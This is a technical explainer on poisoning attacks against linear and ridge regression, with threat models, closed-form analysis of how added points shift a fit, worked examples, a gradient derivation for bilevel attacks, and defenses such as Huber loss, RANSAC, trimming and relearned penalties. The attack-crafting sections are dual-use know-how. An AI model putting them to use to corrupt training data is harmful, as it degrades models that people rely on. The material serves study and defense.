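# Optimization-based poisoning of linear regression and trimmed-loss defenses

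## Background: linear regression, poisoned training data and kinds of adversary

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls a subset of a model's training data, either by inserting samples or by modifying them. The earliest examples come from computer security and involve worm detection in 2006 and spam filtering in 2008, both of which sort inputs into classes. A regression model predicts a number, such as a house price or a drug dose, which gives the attacker more freedom because the false answer attached to a training example can take any value on a scale. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, carried out what they call the first systematic study of poisoning for linear regression, and later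 papers build on their set-up.

### Linear regression

Each training example consists of features, which are numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ that describe a case, and a response $y$, the number to predict. In a medical dataset the features might describe a patient and the response might be the right dose of a drug. A linear model predicts

$$f(x) = w^\top x + b,$$

where the weights $w$ and the intercept $b$ are what the learner has to find. The residual of a point is the difference between its response and the model's prediction for it. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared residuals. Ordinary least squares picks the weights and intercept with the smallest MSE on the training set.

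Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. In the notation of Jagielski and colleagues, the learner minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i) - y_i\bigr)^2 + \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert_2^2,$$

and the number $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary least squares, and a larger $\lambda$ pulls the weights toward zero. The penalty helps most when some features nearly duplicate others. As scikit-learn's *Linear Models*, the user guide of a Python library, explains, the least-squares fit then becomes highly sensitive to random errors in the responses. LASSO penalizes the sum of the absolute weights instead, which can set some of them exactly to zero. The elastic net mixes the LASSO and ridge penalties.

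Values of $\lambda$ are not directly comparable between sources. For ridge regression, scikit-learn calls the strength "alpha" and adds the penalty to the sum of squared residuals, whereas Jagielski and colleagues add half the penalty to the mean. With 300 points, a $\lambda$ of 0.01 in their formula therefore corresponds to an "alpha" of 1.5 in scikit-learn.

A point's leverage is how strongly its features let its response affect the fitted model. With a single feature, changing the response of a point at the average feature value only raises or lowers the line, while changing the response of a point far from the average also tilts it.

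### The poisoning model

The clean data are the $n$ training points that the attacker did not supply. The attacker chooses $p$ further points, the poisoning points, and adds them, so that the learner receives $n + p$ points in all. Events then run in this order:

1. The attacker chooses the $p$ points and puts them into the training set.
2. The defender, who cannot tell from the outset which points are which, may filter them or reduce their weight. Many systems skip this step.
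3. The learner fits the model to whatever remains.
4. The experimenter measures the model's MSE on clean test data.

An attacker who accounts for the refit in step 3 when making the choice in step 1 faces a bilevel problem, an optimization problem that has another optimization problem as a constraint. Jagielski and colleagues score an attack by the difference in test MSE between the poisoned model and the model the learner would have fitted without poison. They also record how long the attack takes to compute.

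Every feature and response is first rescaled to the interval $[0,1]$. A model that always predicts 0.5 then has an MSE of at most 0.25, so a poisoned model with an MSE above 0.25 does worse than this constant guess.

The same interval bounds the attacker, who may set the features and response of a poisoning point to any values inside it. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, call the permitted range of responses the feasibility domain. They justify it on the grounds that impossible values, such as a room temperature of −400 degrees Celsius, would raise suspicion. Without some such limit the problem would be trivial, because a single point could move the prediction arbitrarily far. Suppose a model has no features and predicts the average response, and that 100 clean responses average 0.5. Adding one response of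 1,000 would raise the prediction to about 10.4. Under the bound, one point can raise it only to 0.505, and 20 points with a response of 1 raise it only to 0.583. The attacker tries to do more damage than this within the bounds by choosing features as well as responses.

Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, instead allow any point whose combined vector of features and response is shorter than a fixed "energy budget".

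### Counting the poison

Two measures of the amount of poison are in use. The poisoning ratio is the number of poisoning points per clean point, and the poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the whole training set:

$$\alpha = \frac{p}{n}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{p}{n+p} = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Adding 20 poisoned points to 100 clean ones gives a ratio of $\alpha = 0.20$ and a rate of $\varepsilon = 0.167$. The attacker would need to add 25 points to reach $\varepsilon = 0.20$. The difference hardly matters for small amounts of poison (adding 2 points to 100 gives a ratio of 0.020 and a rate of 0.0196), but at the upper end of the usual experiments the rate is a sixth lower than the ratio.

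Papers differ on whether they use the ratio of poisoned to clean points or the rate, which is the poisoned share of the whole training set. Jagielski and colleagues define both, but they misprint the rate as $n/N$. Their formula $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ requires $p/N$, where $p$ is the number of poisoned points and $N$ is the total. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses $\alpha$ for the rate, and *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) also uses the rate. Müller and colleagues describe their $\varepsilon$ as the fraction of poisoned samples in the dataset, which is the rate. But their pseudocode for TRIM, a defense that refits the model on the points with the smallest residuals, keeps a share $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the data, which is correct only if $\varepsilon$ is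 the ratio.

Jagielski and colleagues note that earlier work rarely uses a poisoning rate above 20 percent, on the grounds that an attacker can control only a small part of the participants in a crowdsourcing project or of the packets in a network. Wen and colleagues treat 20 percent as the worst case a defender needs to assume. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that the rate could be higher, because industrial sensors come from a few suppliers and many devices therefore share the same flaw. An attacker who has broken into one device can break into the rest with almost no extra effort, and may even prefer many slightly wrong points to a few obviously wrong ones.

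### Where an attacker could add points

The share of training data that an adversary can plausibly poison depends on how the data are collected. Müller and colleagues' case study uses a dataset for predicting doses of warfarin, a blood thinner that leads to bleeding if the dose is too high and clotting if it is too low. An international consortium pooled the data from 59 contributors, who supplied 1.7 percent each on average. One malicious contributor is plausible, but poisoning a fifth of the dataset would take about twelve average contributors acting together. In a dataset collected from sensors, a single flaw in a common type of sensor could affect more than a fifth of the data at once.

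Jagielski and colleagues also point to personalized medicine, in a scenario where many patients' devices send in measurements and a few send false ones. They mention threat-detection models that learn from public platforms such as VirusTotal, where attackers can submit entries like anyone else. Wen and colleagues add the regular retraining of existing models on data from outside parties. In all these settings, the model's owner keeps accepting new points from people or machines that the owner cannot vouch for. However, the researchers test their attacks on existing datasets, not on live systems. The settings therefore support the claim that an attacker could add points, but they don't show how often this happens.

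### What the attacker wants and knows

An availability attack aims to raise the prediction error everywhere, until the model is useless. A targeted attack, which Jagielski and colleagues call an integrity attack, aims to cause wrong predictions for chosen cases while leaving the others intact. Jagielski, Wen, Carnerero-Cano and their respective colleagues all study availability attacks. A targeted attacker can use the same optimization and measure the damage only on the chosen cases. Li and colleagues consider a third aim, changing a single weight. Shrinking a weight toward zero can make an important variable look irrelevant to anyone who reads the model as an explanation, and flipping its sign can make a harmful factor look beneficial.

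In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm. This is a strong assumption, made mainly to test a system against the worst case, as Vassilev and colleagues explain. An attacker without access to the real training set can compute the poisoning points on substitute data, a separate sample from the same source. Jagielski and colleagues call this attack "black-box", but Wen and colleagues prefer "grey-box" because the attacker still knows the features and the learning algorithm. Vassilev and colleagues' usage supports that preference, since they reserve "black-box" for an attacker who has minimal knowledge of the system and can perhaps send it queries. Müller and colleagues consider an attacker closer to that description, who has a small substitute dataset and doesn't know what type of regression the victim uses.

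An attacker who knows the training data, the features and the model may still not know the defense. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume such an attacker and compute the attack against an undefended model. Results against a defense can therefore differ considerably depending on whether the attacker planned for it.

### Adding points and altering them

An attacker who only adds points leaves all $n$ clean points in the training set, so a defender who removed exactly the $p$ added points would recover the original fit. If the attacker instead alters existing points, their original values are lost and filtering cannot restore them.

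The standard attacker in this literature adds points to the training data, but some papers consider attackers who alter existing points. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) contains an example in which the attacker starts from real data points and shifts their responses, with a limit on the total change. Li and colleagues first analyze an attacker who adds one point, then a stronger one who adds a rank-one matrix to the whole feature matrix, which includes changing one entry or deleting one point as special cases. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues classify attackers by whether they control only a point's response, only its features, or both, and their own attacker controls both.

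### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

Statisticians who prove theorems about corrupted regression data classify adversaries by what they see before they act. Their usual starting point is the model

$$y_i = \langle w^*, x_i \rangle + \text{noise}_i + b_i,$$

in which $w^*$ holds the true weights and $b_i$ is the corruption of the $i$-th response, equal to zero for the points that the adversary leaves alone.

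An oblivious adversary fixes the corruptions $b_i$ without seeing the features or the noise. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues, 2019) allows corruptions of any size but requires them to be statistically independent of the features and the noise. The oblivious adversary in *Robust Linear Regression for General Feature Distribution* (Norman, Weinberger and Levy, 2022) knows the true weights and the probability distributions from which the data are drawn, but not the actual draws.

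An adaptive adversary chooses its corruptions after seeing the data and possibly the learning algorithm. *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (2018) uses a strong form, in which the adversary inspects the sample and replaces a fixed fraction of it with arbitrary points. Guarantees proved for oblivious noise are far stronger than any that are possible against such an adversary.

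A white-box poisoner is clearly adaptive. An attacker with substitute data is harder to classify. This attacker resembles an oblivious adversary in that it never sees the training sample, but it chooses the features and response of each poisoning point together. The false response therefore depends on the features, which violates the independence condition.

"Adaptive" and "oblivious" also have other meanings in related work. Security researchers call an attack adaptive when the attacker knows which defense is in place and designs the attack around it. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2024) call an adversary oblivious if it commits to a corruption rule before the sample is drawn, even if the rule treats different points differently. They prove that such an adversary is as powerful as an adaptive one, up to a polynomial increase in the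 sample size. Their result does not apply to the oblivious noise in the regression theorems, because their oblivious adversary may corrupt a response based on the corresponding features.

### Two older defenses: Huber regression and RANSAC

Robust statistics had methods for bad data long before anyone studied poisoning, and two of them serve as standard comparisons. Huber regression replaces the squared loss with one that is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. For a residual $s$ and a threshold $R$, Norman and colleagues write it as

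$$h_R(s) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}s^2 & \text{if } |s| \le R,\\ R\left(|s| - \tfrac{1}{2}R\right) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Under half the squared loss, a point's influence on the fit grows in proportion to its residual. The Huber loss caps the residual's contribution at $R$. With $R = 0.1$, a point with a residual of 0.8 contributes 0.1 instead of 0.8, so an outlier still has some influence. The gradient multiplies this capped value by the point's features, which are not capped, so a point with high leverage still has more influence than other points with the same residual.

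RANSAC, introduced in *Random Sample Consensus* (Fischler and Bolles, 1981), discards suspected outliers altogether. It was devised for image analysis, where automatic feature detectors make gross errors. The algorithm fits a model to a small random subset of the data and counts how many points in the full dataset have residuals within a set threshold. After many repetitions, it selects the fit with the most such points and refits the model on those points. Suggala and colleagues class RANSAC among methods that are mostly heuristic and lack strong guarantees. Jagielski and colleagues object that RANSAC and Huber regression handle noise and stray outliers, but an attacker can mislead the fit with points that resemble the clean data. In RANSAC, any poisoning point within the threshold of a wrong model adds to that model's count.

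## How added points move a least-squares or ridge fit

Least squares has a closed-form solution, so one can calculate exactly how far an added point will move the model and which points do the most damage.

### One added point

To keep the notation short, give every point an extra feature that always equals 1; the weight on it then serves as the intercept. Put the clean feature vectors into the rows of a matrix $X$ and the clean responses into a vector $y$. The clean fit is

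$$\hat\theta = A^{-1}X^\top y, \qquad A = X^\top X .$$

Now the attacker adds a point with features $x_0$ and response $y_0$. The refitted weights $\theta'$ solve

$$(A + x_0x_0^\top)\,\theta' = X^\top y + x_0y_0 .$$

Because $X^\top y = A\hat\theta$, subtracting $(A + x_0x_0^\top)\hat\theta$ from both sides gives

$$(A + x_0x_0^\top)(\theta' - \hat\theta) = r\,x_0, \qquad r = y_0 - x_0^\top\hat\theta .$$

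Here $r$ is the new point's residual under the clean fit, before the model has reacted to it. Trying a shift of the form $c\,A^{-1}x_0$ turns the equation into $c(1+h) = r$, and so

$$\theta' - \hat\theta = \frac{r}{1+h}\,A^{-1}x_0, \qquad h = x_0^\top A^{-1}x_0 .$$

This is a rank-one update because the matrix $x_0x_0^\top$ that the new point adds to $A$ has rank one. The number $h$ is the point's leverage relative to the clean data. Textbooks usually give leverage as $h/(1+h)$, its value once the point is in the training set. The prediction at $x_0$ moves by $r\,h/(1+h)$, so it moves about 3 percent of the way toward the new point's label when $h = 0.03$ and halfway when $h = 1$.

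The shift is the product of a residual term and a leverage term, so it is zero if either term is zero. A point that lies on the clean model does not move the fit, however extreme its features are, and a point with a huge residual but almost no leverage barely moves it.

The clean fit already minimizes the squared error on the clean points, so moving away from it raises their average squared error by a purely quadratic amount:

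$$\frac{1}{n}(\theta'-\hat\theta)^\top A\,(\theta'-\hat\theta) = \frac{r^2}{n}\cdot\frac{h}{(1+h)^2}.$$

The damage grows with the square of the residual. It also grows with leverage $h$, but only up to $h = 1$. Beyond that, a slight tilt of the model is enough to reach the poisoning point, so the error on the clean points increases less. With many clean points and few features, $h$ usually stays far below 1, though nearly duplicate features can make it larger.

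### Several added points

For $p$ poisoning points with features $x_j$ and clean-fit residuals $r_j$, the same subtraction gives

$$\theta' - \hat\theta = \Bigl(A + \sum_j x_jx_j^\top\Bigr)^{-1}\sum_j r_j\,x_j .$$

Each added point contributes its residual times its feature vector, and these contributions add as vectors. Each added point also enlarges the matrix inside the brackets, whatever the point's response. This shrinks the matrix's inverse, so each further point moves the model a little less.

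The poisoned fit depends on the clean responses only through $X^\top y$. Jagielski and colleagues use this to prove that replacing every clean response with its least-squares prediction leaves the poisoned fit unchanged. Once the clean fit is given, noise around the clean model therefore does not affect the shift. The replacement also works for ridge regression, as long as the substituted values are the least-squares predictions rather than the ridge predictions.

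### A worked example with 110 points

Take one feature and a line through the origin. The 100 clean points sit at $x = 0.005, 0.015, \dots, 0.995$ and have responses $y = 0.5x$. The sum of their squared features is 33.33. Ten added points then move the slope by

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_j x_j\,(y_j - 0.5x_j)}{33.33 + \sum_j x_j^2}.$$

The poisoning ratio is $\alpha = 0.10$ and the poisoning rate is $\varepsilon = 0.091$.

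If all ten points are at $(1,1)$, each has a residual of 0.5, so $\Delta = 5/43.33 = 0.1154$ and the slope rises from 0.5 to 0.615. On clean test data spread evenly over $[0,1]$, the prediction is off by $0.1154x$. The average of $x^2$ is $1/3$, so the excess MSE is $0.1154^2/3 = 0.00444$.

Now suppose the ten features and ten responses are independent, uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. A single term $x(y - 0.5x)$ averages $\tfrac14 - \tfrac16 = \tfrac1{12}$, so the numerator averages 0.833. The denominator averages 36.67, and the slope moves by about 0.023 on average. The excess MSE depends on the average *squared* shift, so variation between draws also contributes. One term has a variance of $\tfrac{13}{360} - \tfrac1{144} = 0.0292$, and with ten terms the shift has a standard deviation of about 0.0148. The average squared shift is $0.0228^2 + 0.0148^2 = 0.00074$, and a third of that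 is an excess MSE of 0.000245.

The aligned points do about 18 times as much damage as the random ones. Leaving out the variance would give a ratio of about 26.

| Ten added points | Shift in slope | Excess MSE |
|---|---|---|
| all at $(1, 1)$ | +0.115 | 0.0044 |
| all at $(1, 0)$ | −0.115 | 0.0044 |
| all at $(0.81, 1)$ | +0.121 | 0.0049 |
| five at $(1, 1)$, five at $(1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| all at $(0, 1)$ | 0 | 0 |
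| all at $(1, 0.5)$ | 0 | 0 |
| uniformly random | +0.023 on average | 0.00025 on average |

The points at $(0,1)$ have the largest residual possible in the square but no leverage, because every line through the origin predicts 0 there. The points at $(1,0.5)$ have the most leverage but no residual.

The factor of 18 comes from an illustration and should not be applied to real datasets, for which researchers have measured the damage directly. It is also a ratio of *excess* errors. If the clean responses had noise variance 0.01, the aligned attack would raise the test MSE from roughly 0.010 to 0.014, while the random points would leave it close to 0.010.

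### Why random errors partly cancel

One point at $(1,1)$ contributes $a = 0.5$, while the contribution of one random point has mean $m$ and variance $v$. With $p$ points, the squared sum in the numerator is $p^2a^2$ for the aligned attack and averages $p^2m^2 + pv$ for the random one. For ten points, these values are 25 and 0.99, respectively. The variance term $pv$ grows only in proportion to $p$ because random contributions of opposite sign offset each other, whereas the aligned attack's squared sum grows with $p^2$. With a single added point, the aligned attack does only about 6.7 times the damage of a random one.

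The effects of the random points in this example only partly cancel. Uniform responses average 0.5, but the clean line lies below 0.5 everywhere except at its right end, so the random points push the slope upward more often than downward. If their responses were scattered evenly around the clean line, $m$ would be zero and only the $pv$ term would remain. The apparent harm from "random outliers" therefore depends a good deal on how the experimenter draws them.

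Added points with high leverage can still leave the fit unchanged if their residuals cancel. For example, five points at $(1,1)$ and five at $(1,0)$ all have maximal leverage and residuals of magnitude 0.5, but the two groups' residuals have opposite signs, so together they do not change the slope.

### Why the worst points tend to lie at corners

If the features of the poisoning points are fixed, some choice of zeros and ones for their responses is at least as damaging as any choice in between. The refitted weights are a linear function of the poisoned responses, and the MSE on clean data is a convex quadratic function of the weights. The MSE is therefore convex in the responses, and a convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner. The argument holds for least squares and for ridge regression with a fixed penalty.

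The most damaging feature values can lie inside the allowed range, because moving a point's features changes both its leverage and its residual. Leverage is convex in $x_0$, so it peaks at a corner. In the example, however, the most damaging place for ten points is $(0.81, 1)$, slightly inside the range. Moving them to $x = 1$ would add leverage, but the clean line is higher there, so the residual would drop from 0.60 to 0.50. With one feature and no intercept, the gradient formula of Jagielski and colleagues is zero at such an interior optimum, where $2wx = y$ and $w$ is the refitted slope. Here $w = 0.621$ and $y = 1$, so $x = 0.805$. Excess MSE is only about 10 percent higher there than at the corner.

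A rule that always picks corners can therefore come close to the optimum with very little computation, and Jagielski and colleagues built a fast attack on that observation. Against ridge regression on a dataset of PDF malware with responses of only 0 or 1, it outperformed their gradient-based attacks by 40 percent. They believe it did better because the ridge loss is convex and the attacker's maximum lies in the corners, and they add that this need not hold for LASSO. But the attacker maximizes a different function, which is not convex in the features, so the convexity of the learner's loss doesn't prove that the maximum lies in the corners. The gradient-based attacks may have done worse partly because their search stopped at a poor local optimum.

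### What the ridge penalty changes

Let $\kappa = N\lambda/2$ be the strength of the penalty on the scale of the *sum* of squared residuals, for a training set of $N$ points. Ridge regression replaces $A$ by $A + \kappa I$ (with a zero in place of $\kappa$ for the intercept), and the rank-one update keeps its form:

$$\theta'_\kappa - \hat\theta_\kappa = \frac{r_\kappa}{1+h_\kappa}\,(A+\kappa I)^{-1}x_0, \qquad h_\kappa = x_0^\top(A+\kappa I)^{-1}x_0 .$$

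The penalty lowers the leverage of every point that has any nonzero feature. For a given small residual, it also shrinks the shift. But it pulls the clean fit toward zero as well, so the residual $r_\kappa$ is no longer the same. Both effects show up when the learner in the example adds a penalty and keeps it fixed during the attack:

| $\kappa$ | Clean slope (MSE) | Ten points at $(1,1)$ | Ten points at $(1,0)$ |
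|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 (0) | 0.615 (0.0044) | 0.385 (0.0044) |
| 3.33 | 0.455 (0.0007) | 0.571 (0.0017) | 0.357 (0.0068) |
| 10 | 0.385 (0.0044) | 0.500 (0) | 0.313 (0.0117) |

With poisoning points at $(1,1)$ and $\kappa = 10$, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0.18$ with 110 points, the poisoned model recovers the true slope because the attack and the penalty's bias happen to cancel. The attack still shifts the slope by 0.115, since the penalty lowers the clean line and so increases the residual of each poisoning point. An attacker who knows about the penalty will choose $(1,0)$ instead. Those points move the slope by only 0.072, but in the same direction as the bias, and the MSE is more than twice as high as with no penalty.

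Ridge regression helps little in the one-feature example because the feature is well spread, so the clean data already determine its weight well. An attacker can do more damage when two features are nearly duplicates. Suppose the average of two features is spread over $[0,1]$ as before, but their difference is typically only 0.045, and the clean responses are $0.25x_1 + 0.25x_2$. The clean data then give almost no information about how to divide the weight between the two features. A single added point at $x = (0.4, 0)$, which is not a corner of the permitted square, has a leverage of 0.80, compared with 0.03 for a point at $(1,1)$. With a response of 1, it raises the MSE to 0.0020, about 28 times what the best single point achieves in the one-feature example.

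A penalty of $\kappa = 3.33$ cuts the leverage of that point to 0.024. The most damaging single point is now at $(1,1)$ with a response of 0. It brings the MSE to 0.00046, of which the bias on clean data accounts for 0.00019. So the penalty protects the directions in which the clean features hardly vary, but it worsens the fit when nobody attacks.

### Relearning the penalty under attack

Both examples keep $\kappa$ fixed, but a learner who retunes the penalty after the attack might choose a different value. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, argue that experiments with a constant penalty make regularized models look more fragile than they are. They let the learner choose $\lambda$ to minimize the loss on a small trusted validation set, while the attacker chooses the poisoning points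 to maximize that same loss:

$$\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{D_p}\; \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{val}}, w^*) \quad\text{where}\quad w^* \in \arg\min_w \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}}\cup D_p, \lambda, w).$$

The attacker knows the validation set but cannot alter it. Ordinary cross-validation on the poisoned training set would not be an adequate substitute for it, because every split would contain poisoned points.

The 2021 experiments used logistic regression, a linear model that sorts inputs into two classes, not linear regression. The tasks were to tell handwritten zeros from eights, T-shirts from pullovers, and dogs from fish. The attacker fixed the false labels in advance and optimized only the features. With a very small penalty, or one tuned by five-fold cross-validation on clean data, the attacks raised the test error sharply. A very large penalty kept the error nearly flat as the poison increased, but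 the model fitted badly even without an attack. The relearned penalty matched the clean-tuned one without poison and came close to the very large one as the poison increased.

In a longer follow-up study, *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues extended the design to neural networks with two hidden layers and to the absolute-value penalty that LASSO uses. Each of the three image tasks had 5,000 training points and a trusted validation set of 500 or 1,000. The attacker replaced up to 1,750 training points in batches of 350, for a poisoning rate of up to $\varepsilon = 0.35$. They averaged every result over ten random splits of the data. For logistic regression, they compared no penalty, a very large penalty, one tuned on clean data and the relearned one. For the networks, they left out tuning on clean data because it would have taken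 too much computation.

The pattern from 2021 held for both kinds of model and both kinds of penalty. In logistic regression, the relearned penalty rose with the amount of poison and then leveled off. The benefit was larger for the neural networks, which give an attacker more freedom to change the decision boundary. A larger validation set did not always help the learner, because this attacker can read it too. With relearned penalties, smaller validation sets gave lower test errors on two of the three tasks and higher errors on the third.

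None of this work measures how a relearned penalty would protect linear regression. Carnerero Cano's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning*, which brings the work together, also applies the relearning attack to classifiers and treats regression separately. In their 2026 experiments on linear regression, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ by cross-validation, but on clean data. The resulting values were so low that the models performed much like unpenalized ones, and they set $\lambda = 0$ for all the attacks they report.

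The benefit may not carry over in full. In the logistic regression experiments, poison increased the size of the weights when there was no penalty, and a penalty is good at shrinking weights. In the one-feature example above, a learner with trusted data would respond to ten points at $(1,1)$ by raising $\kappa$ to 10 and would recover the true slope. If the ten points were at $(1,0)$ instead, the learner would choose $\kappa = 0$, because any penalty makes the fit worse, and the excess MSE would stay at 0.0044. An attacker who can choose the response freely can therefore push the fit in the direction where a penalty doesn't help. With many correlated features, though, much of the possible damage lies in directions that a penalty does suppress, so relearning $\lambda$ could still help.

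## Searching for poisoning points by gradient ascent

With one feature, an attacker can find the most damaging place for a poisoning point by trying a handful of positions. The house-price dataset of Jagielski and colleagues has 275 features after preprocessing, so an attacker who adds 100 points has to choose 27,600 numbers. That space is too large to cover by trial, so the attacker starts from a guess and improves it in small steps, each in the direction that increases the damage fastest.

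### The bilevel problem

Written out, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{D_p}\; W(D', \theta^*) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}}\cup D_p,\, \theta).$$

Here $D_p$ contains the $p$ poisoning points, $D_{\text{tr}}$ is the clean training data, and $D'$ is the clean data on which the attacker measures the damage. The outer level picks the poisoning points that maximize the error $W$ on $D'$. In the inner level, the learner refits its model on both $D_{\text{tr}}$ and $D_p$. In an attack based on substitute data, those data replace $D_{\text{tr}}$.

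The method comes from work on classifiers. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) used gradient ascent to move a single mislabeled point so that it damaged a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. In its examples with handwritten digits, one point raised the error rate from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) generalized the bilevel problem to any learner with a convex and sufficiently regular objective. One of its examples alters the responses of a least-squares fit to hide the warming trend in a century of ice records from a Wisconsin lake. *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) derived the gradient for LASSO, ridge regression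 and the elastic net, and used these methods to select features for detecting malicious PDF files. Jagielski and colleagues started from that gradient.

### Deriving the gradient

The error $W$ depends on a poisoning point only through the refitted model, so the attacker needs to know how that model changes when the point moves slightly. The attacker can derive this from the learner's optimality condition.

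As before, every point has an extra feature equal to 1, so $\theta$ contains the intercept and the weights. Let $N = n+p$ and $\kappa = N\lambda/2$, and let $r_c = y_c - x_c^\top\theta$ be the residual of the poisoning point $(x_c, y_c)$ under the current *poisoned* fit.

**Set the inner gradient to zero.** At the learner's optimum, after multiplication by $N/2$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i^\top\theta - y_i)\,x_i + \kappa\theta = 0,$$

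where the penalty term skips the intercept.

**Differentiate this condition with respect to the poisoning point.** The condition must still hold after the point has moved, so its derivative is zero too. Changing the $k$-th feature $x_{ck}$ has three effects. It changes $\theta$, which enters every term of the sum. It changes the prediction at the poisoning point by $\theta_k$. And it changes the vector $x_c$ that multiplies the point's residual. Together these give

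$$B\,\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial x_{ck}} + \theta_k x_c - r_c e_k = 0, \qquad B = \sum_{i=1}^{N}x_ix_i^\top + \kappa I,$$

where $e_k$ has a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. Up to a constant, $B$ is the Hessian of the training loss, the matrix of its second derivatives.

**Solve the linear system.** The result for a feature, and the corresponding one for the response, are

$$\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial x_{ck}} = B^{-1}(r_c e_k - \theta_k x_c), \qquad \frac{\partial\theta}{\partial y_c} = B^{-1}x_c .$$

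**Apply the chain rule.** Let $g = \nabla_\theta W$ be the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the model, and let $u$ solve $Bu = g$. Then

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial x_{ck}} = r_c u_k - \theta_k\,(x_c^\top u), \qquad \frac{\partial W}{\partial y_c} = x_c^\top u .$$

A single solution $u$ yields the gradient for all features and responses of all poisoning points at the current fit.

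The derivation requires an invertible $B$, which least squares does not always give. For example, if every category of a categorical feature gets its own 0/1 column, those columns add up to the constant feature, and the fit is no longer unique. A ridge penalty fixes this. LASSO needs more care because its penalty has no derivative at zero. Xiao and colleagues assume that the optimality conditions stay valid as the point moves, which gives the same system without a penalty term. Strictly, that system should contain only the features with nonzero weights, because a small move of one point normally leaves the other weights at zero.

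Published versions of the formula disagree. Xiao and colleagues define the loss with half the squared error, and their system is correct for that definition. Jagielski and colleagues drop the half and attribute an extra factor of 2 in their result to the change. The factor should cancel because it multiplies both sides of the system, leaving only $\lambda/2$ in place of $\lambda$. This error only rescales the step, and a line search can make up for that. They also print a matrix where its transpose belongs. This second error matters more because, with two or more features, it replaces much of the movement along the model's weights with movement along the point's own feature vector, which is generally a different direction.

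### Which way the points move

The gradient has a simple reading when the model is least squares, the poison is a small share of the data and the attacker measures error on the clean training points. Write $\hat\theta$ for the clean fit, $\hat w$ for its weights, and $f$ and $\hat f$ for the predictions of the poisoned and clean models. Then $g$ equals $\tfrac{2}{n}A(\theta-\hat\theta)$, with $A$ the sum of $x_ix_i^\top$ over the clean points. Because $B$ is close to $A$, $u$ is close to $\tfrac{2}{n}(\theta-\hat\theta)$, and so

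$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial y_c} \approx \tfrac{2}{n}\bigl(f(x_c)-\hat f(x_c)\bigr), \qquad \frac{\partial W}{\partial x_c} \approx \tfrac{2}{n}\Bigl[r_c\,(w-\hat w) - \bigl(f(x_c)-\hat f(x_c)\bigr)\,w\Bigr].$$

The response moves up if the poison has already raised the model's prediction at $x_c$, and down if the poison has lowered it. A point on the side toward which the fit has shifted therefore moves further from the original line.

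The update to a poisoning point's features has two terms. For a point above the poisoned fit, at a place where the fit has risen, the term with $w-\hat w$ moves the features in the direction in which the weights have changed, which gives the point more leverage over that change. The term with $-w$ moves the features to where the model predicts lower values, which widens the residual. The terms thus increase leverage and residual, the two factors whose product determined the shift in the closed-form calculation, but they can conflict.

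Jagielski and colleagues describe the movement similarly, but their formula for the feature gradient, $\tfrac{2}{n}(f-\hat f)(\hat w-2w)$, does not support the description. It matches the expression above only when the poisoning point lies on the clean line, $y_c = \hat f(x_c)$, and so adds nothing to the shift. For a point beyond the poisoned fit, the term with $w-\hat w$ has the wrong sign. Their general formula, which the attack uses, does not depend on this special case.

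### One step in numbers

The earlier example fits a line through the origin to 100 clean points, with a slope of 0.5 and a sum of squared features of 33.33. The attacker adds one point by copying the features of the clean point $(0.3, 0.15)$ and flipping the response to $1 - 0.15 = 0.85$. The objective is the MSE on the clean training points.

The refit moves the slope to $0.5 + 0.3\times0.70/33.42 = 0.5063$. Next come

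$$g = 2\times0.3333\times0.0063 = 0.0042, \qquad u = \frac{0.0042}{33.42} = 0.000125 .$$

With one feature and no intercept, the feature gradient simplifies to $u\,(y_c - 2\theta x_c)$, which here is $0.000125\times0.546 = 0.000068$. The response gradient is $u\,x_c = 0.000038$. Both are tiny because one point among 101 has little influence, so a step of that length would barely move the point. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues rescale their gradients to length 1 for faster progress. Here, rescaling gives the direction $(0.88, 0.48)$, and a step of length 0.3 takes the point to $(0.56, 0.99)$.

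| | Poisoning point | Slope | Excess MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.30, 0.85) | 0.5063 | 0.000013 |
| After step 1 | (0.56, 0.99) | 0.5119 | 0.000047 |
| After step 2 | (0.74, 1) | 0.5138 | 0.000063 |
| After step 3 | (0.83, 1) | 0.5143 | 0.000068 |
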